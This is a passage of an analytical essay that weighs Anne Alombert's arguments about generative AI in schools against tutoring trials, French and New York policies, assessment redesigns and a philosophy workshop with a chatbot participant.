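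But it isn't enough for a tutor to withhold answers. Khanmigo withheld them too, and most pupils seldom used it. Oreopoulos and Low found that the typical pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The software was free, a click away and available during a compulsory lesson, but pupils had to choose to ask for help. In Sierra Leone, the teacher had built the conversation with Gemini into the lesson, and pupils worked with a partner at the same screen.

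The comparison groups also differed. In Sierra Leone, comparison students got ordinary teaching in a country short of qualified teachers. In Tennessee, they got small-group remedial sessions, and in 14 of the 18 schools at least some of those sessions used other practice software, which leaves an AI tutor less room to improve on them. The Sierra Leone trial also doesn't isolate Gemini's contribution, because the comparison classrooms didn't follow the same routine of pair work and discussion without Gemini.

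Two further experiments suggest that how teachers organise AI use matters. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 6,000 Tennessee pupils a week after they had practised maths with or without AI help. The most encouraging results, which were only marginally significant, came when the AI was part of a system that made pupils master one kind of exercise before moving on. Gallegos gave students guidance on learning with their university's own AI course assistant, and their final-exam scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations.

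Restricting students' use of AI did not increase learning in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025). In the study, 334 university students prepared for an exam that paid them for good results. Some had only a textbook, some had to read on their own before they could use an AI tutor, and some could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students who had it from the start did better than those who had to read first.

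This counts against a rule that students should always struggle alone before they turn to AI. The most likely explanation is that these students had nothing to hand in. They were adults who would benefit only from what they understood on exam day, so they had no reason to copy an answer. A pupil with an essay to submit can have the chatbot produce the work the teacher will mark, so the Turkish result is probably a better guide for that pupil.

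Evidence on lasting effects is still scarce. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million exercises on an adaptive tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions testing what they had retained. Other things changed in those years, including schooling after the pandemic, but the analysis is more persuasive than the fourth MIT session because of its scale and its later tests.

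*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests that such losses could reinforce themselves, as students who delegate their thinking may become less able to do without the tool and so delegate more. This is close to Alombert's account of dependence, but the study did not observe the full cycle. It did find that older students and those with more experience of AI were not automatically more responsible users. If that holds elsewhere, schools can't assume that pupils will use AI more responsibly as they get older or more experienced with it.

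### Scores, recall and interiorization

None of these researchers measured interiorization directly. Asking students to quote a sentence tests a little of the recall that interiorization requires, and a maths exam tests the practice. The MIT interviewers came closest to testing interpretation when they asked people to summarise their arguments, but Stanković and colleagues note that the paper reports no results for that question. Brain signals are an even less direct measure, since someone can work very hard on an essay and learn little from it.

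Alombert would probably make a similar objection to the tutor trials. She said in 2026 that adaptive learning software assesses only individual, standardised skills, whereas knowledge is shared and singular. The distinction is reasonable, but if it makes rising test scores in Sierra Leone weak evidence about knowledge, it does the same for falling scores in Turkey.

Taken as evidence about ordinary school learning, the Turkish experiment supports her claim that students lose something when a machine does the exercise for them. The long-run tutoring data also support it. The gains in Sierra Leone count against her broader view that generative AI, as the technology giants now deploy it, is inherently toxic, because the students used a commercial Google product and on average learned more than their peers. Those gains are compatible with her argument about automated writing, since the students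 were solving maths problems and she welcomes active uses of this kind.

Her claim about writing remains the least tested. Kosmyna and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT improved students' essays but made no significant difference to what they learned about the subject. This is roughly what she would predict. But none of these experiments followed pupils who wrote with a chatbot for a whole school year and then asked them to build an argument alone.

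## Her proposals for teaching, from digital culture in 2022 to assessment in 2026

Alombert's first proposals for schools predate ChatGPT. In *Interview Anne Alombert (CNNUM)*, she agreed that pupils probably need to learn some coding, but said that above all they need to understand how the digital revolution affects knowledge, social life, politics and the environment. She called this understanding "digital culture".

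She wanted schools to teach both the history of technology and its anthropology, the study of how tools shape the way people live. Pupils would learn where computing came from, how the web changed over thirty years and what else it could have become. She doubted that people could invent new technologies if they thought the existing platforms were the only ones possible. She also thought it was hard to reflect on the environmental impact of digital technology without learning to take apart and repair a phone.

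She also proposed media education, since pupils have to judge a mass of information while apps compete for their attention. But she thought warning pupils about risks was not enough, because it left them passively receiving whatever the algorithms suggested. She wanted them to publish, for example by contributing to an online encyclopedia, annotating shared documents or making programmes for a web radio station.

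Her interviewer asked how schools could teach such a political subject impartially. She replied that schools need not take sides, only help people understand, discuss and, if necessary, criticise the technologies around them. This is difficult because she has firm views about which business models do harm, and a teacher who presented those views as settled would be taking a side. A class could still compare how Wikipedia's editors and TikTok's algorithm select what people see, and debate the results.

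ChatGPT created a problem for the publishing projects, since pupils can now generate an encyclopedia article as easily as an essay. Her June 2026 proposals deal mostly with how pupils learn to write and what teachers should mark.

### Basic skills and the calculator comparison

People often compare chatbots with calculators, which schools came to accept. Alombert uses the comparison to argue that pupils should learn written multiplication before they use calculators, and learn to write with a pencil and make an argument before they write prompts. In the discussion with Verdier and Lemoine that she and colleagues published, she said that people can use a technology critically only if they have retraced all the technical development behind it. Verdier added that French naval officers begin their training on a sailing ship.

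Taken literally, the rule is too strict, since nobody learns to use a slide rule before a calculator. Teachers have to identify the earlier skills that pupils need to use the later tool well. Mental arithmetic is one, because a pupil who knows that 48 × 21 is close to 1,000 will notice when a typing mistake gives the wrong answer. Arguing is another, since pupils who have never built an argument can hardly judge a generated one. The case for writing by hand is weaker, because pupils can also learn to argue at a keyboard.

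The media theorist Katia Schwerzmann (2025), in *Intelligence artificielle générative*, a lecture for teachers in Switzerland, thinks the comparison with calculators is itself misleading. A calculator does a very small part of a mathematical task, and the pupil still has to turn the problem into a calculation. A language model can do an entire humanities assignment, from finding and interpreting sources to writing up the argument. Schools introduce even the calculator only after pupils have learned the basic operations.

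Schwerzmann's point makes Alombert's rule of "basic skills first" harder to apply. Most pupils finish learning to multiply, and a calculator then does them little harm. Learning to interpret a text has no such end, and Schwerzmann says it continues at university. A teacher can therefore use the rule to decide roughly when to allow calculators, but not when to allow chatbots.

### Marking singular and collective work

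Alombert's most original proposal is that teachers assess how singular a student's interpretation is and how far the work is collective, instead of individual performance on standardised exercises. She argues that nobody can automate what is singular and collective, so students would probably be less inclined to hand such work to an AI. She wants teachers in every subject to ask how they could reward these qualities, but leaves the details to them.

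As an illustration, suppose that a teacher sets the earlier question about whether Kant thought books help people to think for themselves. The class has 30 pupils. Ordinarily they would write the essay at home, and the teacher would mark it out of 20. Redesigned by Alombert's criteria, the assignment might run as follows:

1. In class, without devices, each pupil reads Kant's essay and writes a page by hand about two passages that seem to clash, and about a time when a book did the pupil's thinking or provoked it (6 marks).
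2. In groups of five, pupils combine their readings in one annotated copy of the text. They sign their notes and leave real disagreements standing (4 marks, shared by the group).
3. At home, each pupil writes a short essay defending one reading. Pupils may ask a chatbot for objections once they have a draft, and must quote the best objection and answer it (5 marks).
4. Back in class, each pupil spends three minutes answering a question about a classmate's note (5 marks).

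GIPN-GTIA (2026), a group of French school inspectors, already recommends similar methods in a note on homework and exams. The group advises teachers to ask for first drafts, annotated plans and prompts, and to alternate homework with guided work in class. It also suggests asking pupils which parts of an AI's output they kept, changed or rejected.

### Can a chatbot do singular and collective work?

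If singularity means an interpretation that grows out of one person's past, then almost by definition a chatbot can't produce it for someone else. But a chatbot can easily invent a memory of copying from a revision guide, and the teacher, who sees only the text, has no way to check it.

If the results of Doshi and Hauser's short-story experiment hold for essays, a teacher who marks each essay separately for originality might give AI-assisted work a higher mark. Comparing all the essays might show that some resemble one another, but it wouldn't prove which pupils had used AI.

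Evidence on coursework supports this. According to Developpez.com's *Le MIT met en garde*, an MIT committee found that AI can now credibly do most undergraduate assignments, and proposed a return to oral and paper exams, among other measures. The finding concerns assignments in general, not ones designed to Alombert's criteria.

Asking pupils to explain their work doesn't solve the problem if they can prepare the explanation with a chatbot. Schwerzmann describes a programming project at an upper-secondary school in Morges, Switzerland, where pupils were allowed to use ChatGPT if they could explain their code. They generated code they didn't understand, then generated the explanation too. Pupils could use a chatbot in the same way to produce the drafts and annotated plans that the inspectors want.

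Group work is no safer, because one member can generate the whole group's contribution with AI. In the Kant assignment, the handwritten page and the spoken answer are the hardest parts to fake because the teacher is in the room. Supervision would protect a dull, standardised exercise just as well. The merit of Alombert's criteria is that they give pupils a reason to do the thinking. Her prediction that pupils would then rely less on AI is plausible, but she offers no evidence for it.

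Her criteria are also hard to reconcile with her advice about basic skills. Beginners need standardised exercises, because spelling and multiplication have right answers that everyone must learn. Schwerzmann makes a related point about essays, saying that pupils have to learn the norms of writing before they can challenge them. Assessing singularity therefore suits a final-year philosophy class much better than a class of eight-year-olds.

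### Marking time and fairness

The redesigned assignment takes a lot of time. Three minutes for each of 30 pupils comes to 90 minutes of speaking, not counting the time to change places or ask a second question. A teacher with four such classes would spend six hours of lessons on the last step alone. For each class, the teacher would also have to read 30 handwritten pages and six annotated texts, in addition to the essays. A school could perhaps manage this once a term, but not every fortnight.

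Questioning only some pupils takes less time. GIPN-GTIA recommend an interview when a teacher has doubts about a piece of work, and list possible warning signs such as invented quotations or a perfect structure with little content. They insist that suspicion is never proof and that teachers should not punish anyone without material evidence. But teachers are most likely to question pupils whose writing surprises them, and these may include a weak pupil who has improved.

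Shared marks are another difficulty, because a pupil who does nothing benefits from the others' work and a good pupil in a careless group loses marks. If one member secretly uses a chatbot, the teacher has to decide whether to penalise all five. In the illustration, the group work is worth only 4 of the 20 marks and pupils sign their notes. This limits these problems, though signatures also tempt pupils to divide the work instead of discussing it.

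Marking pupils on singularity may be even less fair. Two teachers will usually agree on whether a multiplication is right, but not on whether a reading of Kant is distinctive. Pupils who discuss books at home may also find it easier to sound original. Teachers could reduce both problems by marking how well pupils support an interpretation from the text, without rewarding unusual opinions. That would keep much of what Alombert wants, since pupils would still have to find and defend an interpretation.

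### Active uses, the video tool and adaptive software

Pupils don't necessarily know how to use AI in the active ways that Alombert wants teachers to encourage. In *IA générative, société et éducation*, the computer scientist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer (2024) describes a study in which pupils had to use ChatGPT to look things up and then write a short explanation. They picked an unsuitable question 49% of the time, no better than chance, and 79% of them asked only one question and didn't challenge the answer. The success rate was 43%. Pupils like these would need a lot of teaching before they could use a chatbot as a coach.

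Oudeyer also reports a more promising design. Researchers used GPT-3 to prepare hints in advance for 75 children aged nine and ten, who read short science texts and had to think up questions that the texts didn't answer. The generated hints worked at least as well as hints written by experts. GPT-3 helped the children come up with their own questions, which is close to what Alombert means by a technology that strengthens people's abilities.

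Her example is the keyword search tool for video recordings, which she developed with researchers in information and communication science and a software developer. It takes the user to the moment when someone says the keyword. A student could use it to search dozens of lectures for the places where a philosopher discusses memory, then listen and compare.

Alombert sees it as an advantage of this tool that viewers can find the part that interests them without watching a whole programme. But a student who hears only the sentence containing the keyword may miss the argument around it, much as a reader can misuse a book's index, so teachers would still have to ask for more than a clip.

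Alombert is much less welcoming to adaptive software, which chooses exercises to suit each pupil. She told Lemoine and Verdier that replacing teachers with AI would certainly not help schools to value singular and collective work. Oudeyer's results complicate her criticism. His team tested such software with about 1,000 primary-school children and compared it with exercise sequences that a specialist in maths teaching designed by hand. The children using the software learned more efficiently and were more motivated, especially those who differed from the "average" pupil.

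The exercises were standardised, as she says, though the sequence each pupil followed was less so. Her objection to replacing teachers still holds, because software that picks the next exercise does only a small part of a teacher's job. But the results are a good reason to let it do that part, particularly for the basic skills she wants pupils to learn first.

### Whether adolescents should have chatbots at all

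Verdier mentioned the AI company Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow chosen values. Alombert replied that society should first discuss whether, and under what conditions, to offer chatbots to adolescents. She doesn't find it moral to give adolescents systems that say "I", and whose workings they don't understand, in order to capture their attention, feelings and data.

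She compared this with medicine, where manufacturers study a drug's side effects before selling it widely. Unlike approved drugs, chatbots change every few months, so a single test would soon be out of date. But researchers can test a particular use in class, as they have in several trials of AI tutors, and a school system can wait for results, as New York City has chosen to do. Developpez.com's *Les écoles publiques de la ville de New York interdisent à plus d'un demi-million d'élèves d'utiliser l'IA générative* reports that the city barred younger pupils from using generative AI in the 2026–27 school year. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, rejected the industry's argument that early AI education was inevitable and promised a study of the effects.

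Schwerzmann also argues that schools do not have to adopt generative AI. In her view, officials justify its use by calling that use "critical" without explaining what they mean. In one such exercise, pupils look for the mistakes in generated code, but this works only if they can already program and the teacher forbids them to use AI. In another, they compare their own writing with a chatbot's, which makes the machine's text the standard and may discourage them. She accepts that generative AI may be useful to adults who have finished their education.

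Schwerzmann and Alombert hold similar views about adolescents but differ on prohibition. Schwerzmann says China blocked access to AI models during national exams, and she cites this as proof that governments can refuse. Alombert and Kokshagina had used China's limits on video games as an example to avoid. A temporary block during exams is much easier to defend than a general ban, since exams already depend on excluding other help.

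French policy takes a middle course. The Ministère de l’Éducation nationale's *L’IA en éducation cadre d’usage* (2025) bars pupils from using generative AI directly before *quatrième*, when they are about 13. From then on they may use it in class under a teacher's supervision. At the lycée, from about 15, they may use it independently for purposes the teacher defines. The ministry also requires training on AI at several stages and forbids staff to make pupils open personal accounts with public AI services. Ludomag's *IA, élèves et cadre d’usage* (2026) reports that ministry officials were still explaining these rules in September 2026.

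The ministry shares Alombert's view that beginners should wait before using AI, but it sets an age, whereas she would look at what pupils can already do. It also treats unauthorised AI use as fraud when no "personal work of appropriation" follows, which comes close to her idea of interiorization. They differ more on assessment. The ministry tells schools to put reasoning and problem-solving first, which AI now does very well. Alombert's emphasis on interpretation and shared work doesn't prevent cheating either, but it better describes what pupils should gain from writing an essay.

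Classroom rules have limited reach. *Faire ses devoirs avec l'IA, ça s'apprend* (Les Cahiers pédagogiques, June 2026) puts the share of pupils using generative AI for homework at nearly 80%. CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital technology, calls general-purpose models a "zone of clandestinity" in schools, because pupils use them on a massive scale outside class and mostly hide it. Whether adolescents should have chatbots, as Alombert asks, is therefore mainly a question for lawmakers and companies. A school that simply forbids chatbots leaves pupils to learn on their own how to use them.

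This is the best argument for Oudeyer's position. He wants all pupils, and their parents and teachers, to acquire "AI literacy", which means knowing enough about how these systems work and affect society to use them well and to vote on them. He distinguishes this from training for a technical job. His team has made short videos on subjects ranging from invented answers to how to write prompts, and he wants schools to train curiosity and the habit of questioning information.

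Much of what Oudeyer would teach overlaps with Alombert's digital culture, and both include politics. Oudeyer puts more weight on using present chatbots competently, while Alombert puts more on knowing that people could build something else. Pupils who already use ChatGPT every week need his lessons sooner, but without hers they might become skilled users who never ask why the product works as it does.

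Michel Tozzi (2026), in *Penser avec l'IA dans un atelier philo*, describes a philosophy workshop that went further than any of these proposals. During 2025–26, about fifteen people, including lycée pupils and philosophers, discussed divisive subjects such as euthanasia and immigration with an AI called Hannah. Christian Belbèze, a computer scientist on the team, built Hannah on ChatGPT. At first it talked too much and sounded like a dogmatic professor. After participants complained, he adjusted it, and it began to raise objections and qualify its own positions. Tozzi says the group gradually accepted it as a full partner in the discussion.

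The workshop suggests that AI can participate in collective work, which Alombert thought nobody could automate. But Hannah didn't do the work for the others, who still had to answer its objections in front of the group. This use is active and more collective than revising alone with a chatbot. Alombert would probably object to the human name and to a machine that speaks as a member of the group. Tozzi's team themselves asked whether it matters who is speaking in a philosophical discussion, if only what is said counts. It matters to Alombert because she wants pupils to learn from meeting people who see things differently and may not want to listen. The organisers' account of a small, motivated group can't establish whether the pupils learned more with Hannah than they would have from one another.
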